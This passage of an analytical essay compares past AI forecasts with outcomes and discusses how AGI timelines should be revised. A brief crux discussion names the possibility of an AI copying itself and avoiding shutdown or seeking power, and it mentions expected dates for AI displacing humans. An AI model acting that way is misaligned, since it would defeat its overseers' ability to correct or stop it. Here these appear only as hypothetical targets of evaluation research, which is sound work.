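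Lab staff and the public also disagree when the wording is the same, with a 52-point gap over a Nobel-level discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of that survey, reports that people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was similar in both groups. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how those abilities would affect jobs.

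Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for only some of the disagreement about AGI. They point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. ESPAI's individual answers are consistent with this, since researchers who read the same HLMI question in the same form still gave dates decades apart.

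## Who was surprised by the progress so far

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but the dates for many shorter-range AI forecasts have passed. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. People who already expected AGI within a few years predicted AI's test scores most accurately. The AI Futures Project expected faster progress than occurred.

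In the table, Hypermind is a crowd forecasting site, and AI Digest is a website that surveys people who follow AI. MATH tests models on competition mathematics, MMLU on exam questions, and QuALITY on long reading passages.

| What they forecast | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 2021 | Hypermind: 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Chance of the MATH result that occurred | 2022 | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Occurred |
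| Chance of the MMLU result that occurred | 2022 | Superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% | Occurred |
| Chance of the QuALITY result that occurred | 2022 | Superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% | Occurred |
| Chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | Around end of 2024 | AI Digest: 62% | 82% |
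| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | Around end of 2024 | AI Digest: 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Around end of 2024 | AI Digest: 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Around end of 2024 | AI Digest: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | April 2025 | *AI 2027*: $18 billion | About $20 billion |
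| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, 2026 | Late 2025 | LEAP experts: 14% | At least 33% |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | By February 2026 | LEAP superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Roughly level by July 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

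Superforecasters in the tournament had given the four AI results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Anyone who makes many forecasts will sometimes see a 10% event happen. Four in a row is harder to blame on bad luck. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied this chance of all four:

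0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 on the experts'. But the results were closely related, because better language models produced most or all of them. Even so, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'. Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so. Other AI questions in the tournament have also resolved, so these numbers exaggerate the surprise if the institute chose to highlight the four most striking results.

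The superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in the first round of the tournament, and their final forecasts were still too low. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the best score from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), a Berkeley professor who had been commissioning AI forecasts since 2021, reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the superforecasters' first-round answers gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be 55% or lower. A model scored 69.6% by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one entrant cited Hypermind's low forecast on the same benchmark as a warning against underestimating progress.

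Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus community and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 against what Metaculus users expected by August 2023. His ranking of Metaculus above the tournament groups is therefore less convincing than his ranking of experts above superforecasters.

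The experts also did better than he had expected from their earlier remarks in conversation. A year before, he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. He attributed part of the improvement to effort, since the tournament asked for formal predictions and offered some money for accuracy. Inside knowledge may have affected other results. One person who entered both contests wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

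Superforecasters and experts scored about equally over all 38 resolved questions, because most weren't about AI test scores. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Companies captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

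The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI specialists may have done better because they knew more, or because specialists are often enthusiastic about their own field and this time their high expectations happened to be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend, were more accurate than the typical member of either group. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no advantage over continuing the trend.

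### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The tournament's entrants set their AI forecasts too low, but they were forecasting before ChatGPT. LEAP's panelists had three more years of evidence, and their first AI forecasts that could be checked were also too low.

In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems. The question counts the best score anyone achieves, so it can't resolve below 33%.

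But the set had only 15 problems. A reader commented that the previous leading models had each solved one, and had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that can solve 20% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in six, so the jump may partly be luck. Forecasters should still have allowed for this, because when several companies keep testing new models on so few problems, the record score will partly reflect luck.

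The time-horizon forecast is harder to excuse. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success was one that takes a skilled person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implied a doubling about every seven months. If they had continued the trend that Redwood Research used in 2025, a doubling every 170 days, they would have said 4.2 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, at 3.1 hours. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December, and a further gain of 10% by then would exceed the experts' median too.

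Superforecasters were slightly more accurate than experts on this question, and by a wider margin when predicting progress on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with a superforecaster baseline from 2024. They expected AI to beat that baseline in 2028, while experts expected 2030. By July 2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute had earlier extended a straight line through past scores and found that models might catch up in around a year, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*. That date was again earlier than any group of people had predicted.

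AI systems have matched the baseline but not yet beaten it, and panelists had warned that even beating it might mean little. Good Judgment lists their reasons. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgement does. The organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them could eventually pass the baseline by chance.

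### Milestones in the researcher survey

ESPAI respondents date dozens of narrower tasks as well as HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved 21 of 32 tasks earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Their HLMI date moved by 13 years, so whatever changed their minds about human-level AI had much less effect on their expectations for particular skills.

Over a longer period, however, most of the predicted dates moved later. Grace and colleagues compared the 18 tasks that researchers had first dated in 2016 and found that 15 had later dates in 2023. The survey's design can produce this result even if progress didn't disappoint researchers. AI Impacts kept asking about every task, including any that machines could already do, and respondents in 2023 couldn't give a date before 2023. If researchers in 2016 had expected a machine to do a task by 2021, and one did it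 in 2019, the date would still have moved later.

The answers about jobs don't have this problem, since machines had clearly not replaced surgeons by 2023. Researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date for AI researchers. They seem to have decided that they had been too optimistic about automating physical and customer-facing work, and too cautious about automating work like their own.

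### Forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest recruited most of its 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than the researchers in ESPAI did. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, compares the AI Digest respondents' forecasts for 2025 with the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

Their forecasts of test scores erred in both directions. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, where they expected a score of 1.1 and the best model got 1.13. They were too low on hacking contests and everyday computer tasks, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted 88% on that test, but all the models that Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems at least once.

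Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The organisers later added o3's results to the information they gave respondents, which made the question much easier for anyone who answered after that.

Survey respondents were least accurate on revenue. They expected the three companies' combined revenue rate to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she expected about $17 billion, though she had overestimated progress on nearly every test.

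The AI Futures Project published more detailed predictions in *AI 2027* and has graded them twice. For each prediction, it divides the actual progress by the progress it had predicted for the same period. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

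In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had caught up, because the team had dropped its old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where SWE-bench Verified results had fallen far short. The first estimate also depended on the averaging method. The team had averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate the other eight. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75% at the time.

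METR's time horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace that the project's model had predicted, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team had mistakenly published in a graph. The scenario's largest qualitative error so far is its prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

*AI 2027* also presented a forecast that not everyone on its team shared. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The slow pace up to August therefore counts against Kokotajlo's forecast more than Lifland's, which was 2030. Three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic surprised the whole team by suggesting faster progress than they had expected.

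In 2021, Kokotajlo described how he expected AI to develop through 2026. Scott Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he got nearly everything right, though Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge. Among the errors Alexander lists, American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and the flood of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come.

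Company leaders' predictions are harder to grade because they are often vague. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that hasn't passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more exactly before assessing the prediction, and put the chance of its coming true at about 6%. It gives the company some credit for naming a date, but argues that Anthropic should also have said what would happen along the way, so that people could check its progress sooner.

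### Does accuracy go with a long-run view?

So far, the best short-term forecasters don't seem to agree about the distant future. If they did, that would be a reason to trust their AGI dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's entrants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. However, this tested views about risk rather than timelines, and someone can expect AGI early and still think it will be safe.

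Epoch AI compared AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

That comparison is between people who mostly expect HLMI within 15 years, so it can't show whether someone who says 2030 is a better forecaster than someone who says 2060. Across groups, those with earlier AGI dates were roughly the ones who better predicted AI test results. In 2022, Metaculus users had the earliest dates, followed by the tournament's experts and then superforecasters, and Steinhardt ranked their accuracy in the same order. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, and a couple of years of unexpectedly fast progress would make anyone with early dates look good.

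### What the misses imply about AGI dates

Some of these misses are directly relevant to longer-range forecasts, such as the LEAP experts' forecast that models will reach eight-hour tasks in 2030. If the time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubles every 170 days, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026. A panelist who underestimated this year's time horizon because she assumed slow growth has probably set the eight-hour date too late for the same reason.

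A model that forecasts AGI can also be wrong about an input that can be measured. Cotra's biological anchors model assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review by Alexander, who puts the true rate at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra's estimate came mainly from an old image-recognition task, where efficiency improved much more slowly than in the most advanced AI. Correcting the rate moves the model's predicted date earlier, regardless of how test scores are interpreted.

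Most AGI forecasts aren't calculated like this, so whether high test scores should change a forecast depends on why the forecaster expects AGI late. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, disagree about AGI by decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think test scores measure progress towards it. If Erdil expected high scores all along, they give him no reason to change his date. The superforecasters of 2022 can't make this argument, because they predicted low scores.

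AI models' test scores probably rise faster than their usefulness. Wiblin points out that METR's tasks are unusually clean, which is also true of tests such as RE-Bench, and companies train their models to do well on the best-known tests.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI's practical effects. AI Digest's respondents were roughly right about test scores but underestimated revenue by half, which reflects how useful customers find the models. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" in 2025, and it did. But they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. Like test scores, revenue doesn't measure human-level ability, because a company can multiply it by selling the same limited help to more people.

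Past forecasts also give reason for caution because some of them expected AGI too soon. Sarma and colleagues mention a long-standing tendency to put AGI 15 to 25 years away. People who said that in the 1970s or 1990s were too early, whatever they thought about the next test. A forecaster can underestimate progress over the next two years and overestimate it over the next thirty if the last obstacles are much harder than the ones before them.

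How far forecasters should move their AGI dates therefore depends on how much of the wait is for abilities that tests measure. Suppose a LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, 24 years from now, and learns that models are improving 1.5 times as fast as she assumed. If her date depends entirely on that pace, the wait falls to 16 years and the date moves to 2042. If half of the wait is for abilities that no current test measures, only the other 12 years shrink to eight, and her date should move to 2046.

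## Whether the revisions show that progress was already expected

Revisions to AGI dates are evidence of whether each group had priced in the progress of recent years, but only after allowing for the way these dates usually shift even without news.

### How a median moves when nothing surprising happens

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it hasn't arrived after n years is 0.93^n, which falls to 50% after about nine and a half years. At the start of 2026, her median arrival date is therefore mid-2035. If 2026 passes without AGI or any surprise, she still gives each coming year 7%, so her median moves back a year to mid-2036.

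If a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, her median date moves one year later for every year that passes without it. If she still says mid-2035 at the start of 2027, she must have raised that yearly chance to about 7.8%. A forecaster whose date hasn't changed may therefore have shifted towards expecting AGI sooner.

Few people think the chance is exactly constant. For other forecasts, the no-news movement per year is roughly:

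chance of arrival this year ÷ chance of arrival in the median year

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving this year and an 8% chance of arriving in her median year, in each case assuming it hasn't arrived earlier. After an uneventful year, she should move her median only three months later. Someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail for decades should move it by more than a year.

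### Metaculus since 2020

The largest revisions on Metaculus came before 2025. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020, which must have been around 2051. If forecasters had assumed the same chance of arrival each year and received no news, that median would have moved to the late 2050s by now. The median for the stricter question, on the first general AI system, was 2040 in October 2022 and July 2031 at the start of 2025. Forecasters would not have moved this date about nine years earlier in little more than two years if they had already expected the progress made in that time.

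The medians since then have followed a less simple pattern. The March 2026 figures come from copies of the forecasts saved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

| When | Weakly general AI | Wait | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | 24 months | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | 21 months | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
| October 2025 | – | – | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
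| Around the start of 2026 | – | – | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 months | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | 6.7 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 | 4.0 years |

Until July 2026, the median forecast consistently put weakly general AI about two years away. The median behaves this way when the yearly chance of arrival is constant and nothing surprising happens, so the unchanging gap alone is no reason to fault the forecast.

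Forecasters' median date for Anthony's question moved 16 months later between July 2025 and July 2026, but their earlier forecast implied an even bigger delay. In July 2025, they gave the question a 25% chance of resolving by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. Drawing straight lines between these points puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. No qualifying system had appeared by then, and removing that 36% moves the median to mid-2029. The forecasters' new median was August 2028, so they had probably seen some evidence for faster progress.

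The median forecast date for general AI moved 28 months later during 2025, more than twice the constant-chance benchmark, so forecasters seem to have been disappointed. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons. People had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at messier work, such as organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. Also, more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from using more computing time per answer, and companies couldn't afford to keep increasing that time at the same rate.

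The swings look smaller when the forecasts are converted to probabilities for a fixed year. Interpolating between the published dates in the same way, I estimate that Metaculus users gave general AI about a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 in August 2025, about 48% that October and about 49% in June 2026. Forecasters seem to have expected most of what happened during those ten months, or at least to have found as much evidence for a later arrival as for an earlier one. By late October 2026, the probability had risen to about 59%, the clearest sign of surprise since the start of 2025, unless different people were forecasting.

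### Researchers and the LEAP panel

Researchers surveyed by ESPAI in 2016 expected human-level AI in 45 years, while those surveyed in 2024 expected it in 18. If the chance of it arriving were the same every year and there had been no news, the expected wait would still have been 45 years. The next table calculates the date each round would have given under those assumptions by adding the years since the previous round to that round's forecast date.

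| Rounds | Date expected without news | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2067 | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2060 or 2061 | 2047 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2048 | 2042 |

By this benchmark, the first row shows that the researchers surveyed had seen enough unexpected progress between 2016 and 2022 to bring their date forward by seven or eight years. The date hardly moved because the passing of time would have largely offset that change, so its stability doesn't show that they had seen nothing unexpected.

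It is reasonable to assume a constant yearly chance for this group. Their combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which works out to about 2.6% a year until 2027 and 2.9% a year after that. Even without this assumption, the date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that shift needs an explanation. Researchers had not expected ChatGPT and the models released around the same time.

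In one contrary result, the people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their date about 11 years further into the future than the benchmark would, although the questions had changed.

LEAP is a cleaner test because the same people answered the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is the rise of humans.

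Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20% of the probability up one level, for example from "credit cards" to "electricity", and the superforecasters' rise to moving 39%.

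An expected level is an average, so the rule against predictable revisions applies to it directly. If the panelists had already expected the progress of those nine months, their averages should have stayed roughly the same. The superforecasters' averages rose more, which fits their having underestimated AI more in the 2022 tournament.

Although the panel as a whole became more impressed by AI over the nine months, most panelists changed their answers only a little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level. If each person who moved more than a level had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

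### Carlsmith's argument for changing your mind early

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is about people who expect AI to become much more capable but will only start worrying about it once it does. He thinks they should be more worried now.

He imagines someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is still abstract to her, so she may guess that she would put the chance at only 20% even if the model were scary smart. That makes her estimate today 18%. When the model arrives and is scary smart, as she expected, her estimate rises to 50%.

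A bettor could profit from her mistake. She would agree today that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell the bettor a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, because she expects the ticket to be worth only $20 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, she will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, with a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these estimates implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if such AI existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

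The same reasoning applies to a forecaster's AGI timeline only if she trusts her future judgement more than her present judgement. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone with a fear of flying who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but who shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks launches make people too excited has no reason to adjust her timeline now for her own future excitement, but she should also ignore that excitement when it comes.

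Carlsmith also allows for some predictable increases in worry. For example, passengers on a river boat might face an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. They will probably see no sign, in which case the waterfall is certain and their risk rises to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches. This effect would not explain a jump to 50%.

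His limits allow fairly large revisions. The superforecasters' chance of human-level AI roughly tripled between the 2022 follow-up survey and LEAP in 2026, though the questions differed. If one person had made both forecasts about the same event, she should have expected at most a one-in-three chance of ever tripling her first estimate. Events with a one-in-three chance are common, so even a revision this large wouldn't prove that she had ignored something predictable.

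### Chance, changing panels and slow learning

All three of ESPAI's revisions gave earlier dates than the constant-chance benchmark, but this is weak evidence that progress surprised respondents, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Metaculus users' forecasts moved in the same direction, but this adds little because both groups were watching the same models. The size of the revision between 2022 and 2023 is stronger evidence.

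Forecasts may also have changed because different people were answering. AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each round, although the change of conferences in 2023 seems to have made little difference. On Metaculus, the number of people forecasting general AI rose from 1,741 in August 2025 to about 1,900 in June 2026. Newcomers can affect the median more than their numbers would imply, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts most of the weight. The median could fall by two years even if nobody changed their mind, provided newcomers expected AGI sooner than the people whose forecasts they displaced. LEAP avoids this problem on its repeated question by comparing average answers from the same people.

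A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that repeatedly revising a forecast in the same direction can be rational when people are learning about something that changes slowly. The commenter cites work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, where forecasts of interest rates seem to move in a predictable direction. Suppose AI progress speeds up, and a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the speed-up is temporary. She sensibly moves her date only part of the way toward the one a lasting speed-up would imply. If the faster pace continues, she becomes more convinced each quarter that it will last, and moves her date again. In hindsight her revisions all go in one direction, but at each step she had no way to know that the next one would too.

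This may describe the past two years well. Wiblin says Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen two to three times as fast as before since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, yet people kept predicting that progress was about to stall. It is a weaker excuse for anyone who never asked how their predicted date for human-level AI would change if the faster pace continued.

### One forecaster's revision after GPT-5

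Most published revisions give only the old date and the new one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also explained what he had expected, so we can see which part of the progress surprised him.

At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

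He did this even though progress had sped up. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. But he had thought it plausible that companies would get much more out of larger training runs, and that models would by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time. Neither happened, so progress was still slower than he had allowed for.

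Some of the change comes from the passage of time. If the yearly chance of full automation were constant, nearly eight months without it would have lowered his 25% to about 22% and his 50% to about 47%. The true effect was smaller, because he can't have thought full automation very likely in early 2025. News therefore accounts for most of the fall in the nearer forecast, but perhaps only half of the fall in the later one.

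He thought full automation by 2029 would probably require models to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would mean task length doubling every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance. He expected AI to automate research engineering around two years after that point, and the rest of the research three to 18 months later. Slower progress in 2025 made this sequence hard to fit in before 2029, but left plenty of time before the mid-2030s. He saw a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure, because another year of steady growth made the trend more trustworthy, but he didn't think this outweighed the disappointing progress.

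One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, GPT-5. OpenAI may have built it to be cheap to run, in which case it was weak evidence of what the company could do. Greenblatt also relied on the trend over the whole year, so the objection only partly weakens his argument.

His lower figure for 2029 looks worse now that progress has sped up again, but that doesn't make the revision a mistake, because he had specified a pace in advance and the models had fallen short of it. He later set a similar test for faster progress, writing in the title of a post that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model really made the company's staff four times as productive.

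### What counted as news in 2026

Wiblin sorted the evidence of early 2026 by whether he had expected it. Models were doubling the length of task they could complete about every four months, which was impressive but no faster than he had predicted, so he didn't count it. Five things did surprise him and made him expect AGI sooner:

- Useful AI agents arrived about a year early.
- AI companies' revenue grew even faster than he had expected.
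- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research.
- Mythos delivered six months of progress in three.
- Giving models longer to think turned out to cost less than he had believed.

AI's continued trouble with messy work, such as running a café, made him favor later dates, but by July he had moved his forecast about a year earlier overall.

The last item on the list suggests that people moved their dates later in 2025 partly because they misread the evidence. An analysis by Redwood Research found that having AI complete a task still cost around 3% of what it cost to pay a person, because the tasks had grown along with the AI's thinking time.

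Wiblin thinks that Mythos jumped ahead because Anthropic trained an unusually large model from scratch, and that companies will do this again every year or two. If he is right, forecasters should already be allowing for the next jump, even if this one surprised them.

Even people who extrapolated trends have underestimated progress. In March 2025, Todd published figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026, and he now says they were too low. He also says that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

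In November, METR's investigation at Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues called the speed-up "very unexpected" and put it five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz replies that many of the people now revising their forecasts should have done so earlier. He asks what they had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

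Forecasters who suspected the companies of exaggerating can learn something from independent confirmation. They should then revise their dates, but the more they had believed the companies, the smaller the revision should be. The AI Futures Project's revision is harder to justify this way, because its model gave such a large speed-up a very low probability in August, when the companies' claims were already public. But if that forecast was badly wrong, a large correction was still better than a small one made for consistency, as Carlsmith says of his own 5%. Metaculus users made a large revision without waiting for METR. Their median date for general AI had reached November 2030 ten days before the investigation came out.

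## Why the groups disagree

The groups disagree even when they answer the same question at the same time, and discussion does little to change that. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about threats to humanity about as much after four months of debate as they had before. The organisers then ran a smaller study to find out why the disagreement persisted.

### Eight weeks of debate about AI risk

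In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were seriously worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

Skeptics and concerned participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median skeptic put it at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

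Misunderstanding and lack of effort don't explain the disagreement. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median member of the concerned group.

The two sides also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

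Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The institute uses two made-up participants to illustrate how informative the better questions were. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and without it her estimate would rise to 29.7%. A skeptic puts the risk at 1%. He sees a 20% chance of an alarming event that would raise his estimate to 3.4%, and without it his estimate would fall to 0.4%. Either event would change that participant's estimate a lot in relative terms,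 but each participant thinks the event is unlikely.

The two sides were also mostly waiting for different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence about AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its abilities would do little to change either group's mind.

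These results are about risk, and the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Even so, the results show that two groups can expect similar technology this century but disagree by four hundred years about when it will dominate the world.

### A pilot study of faster AI progress

In 2025, METR and the institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI would greatly speed up AI research, and what would happen if it did. Progress counted as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

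The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

The superforecasters accounted for nearly all of that movement. A single person who gave the experts' two answers would have to be almost certain that AI will manage month-long projects, or think that its doing so hardly affects the pace of progress. With only eight experts, the medians may also hide individual changes in both directions.

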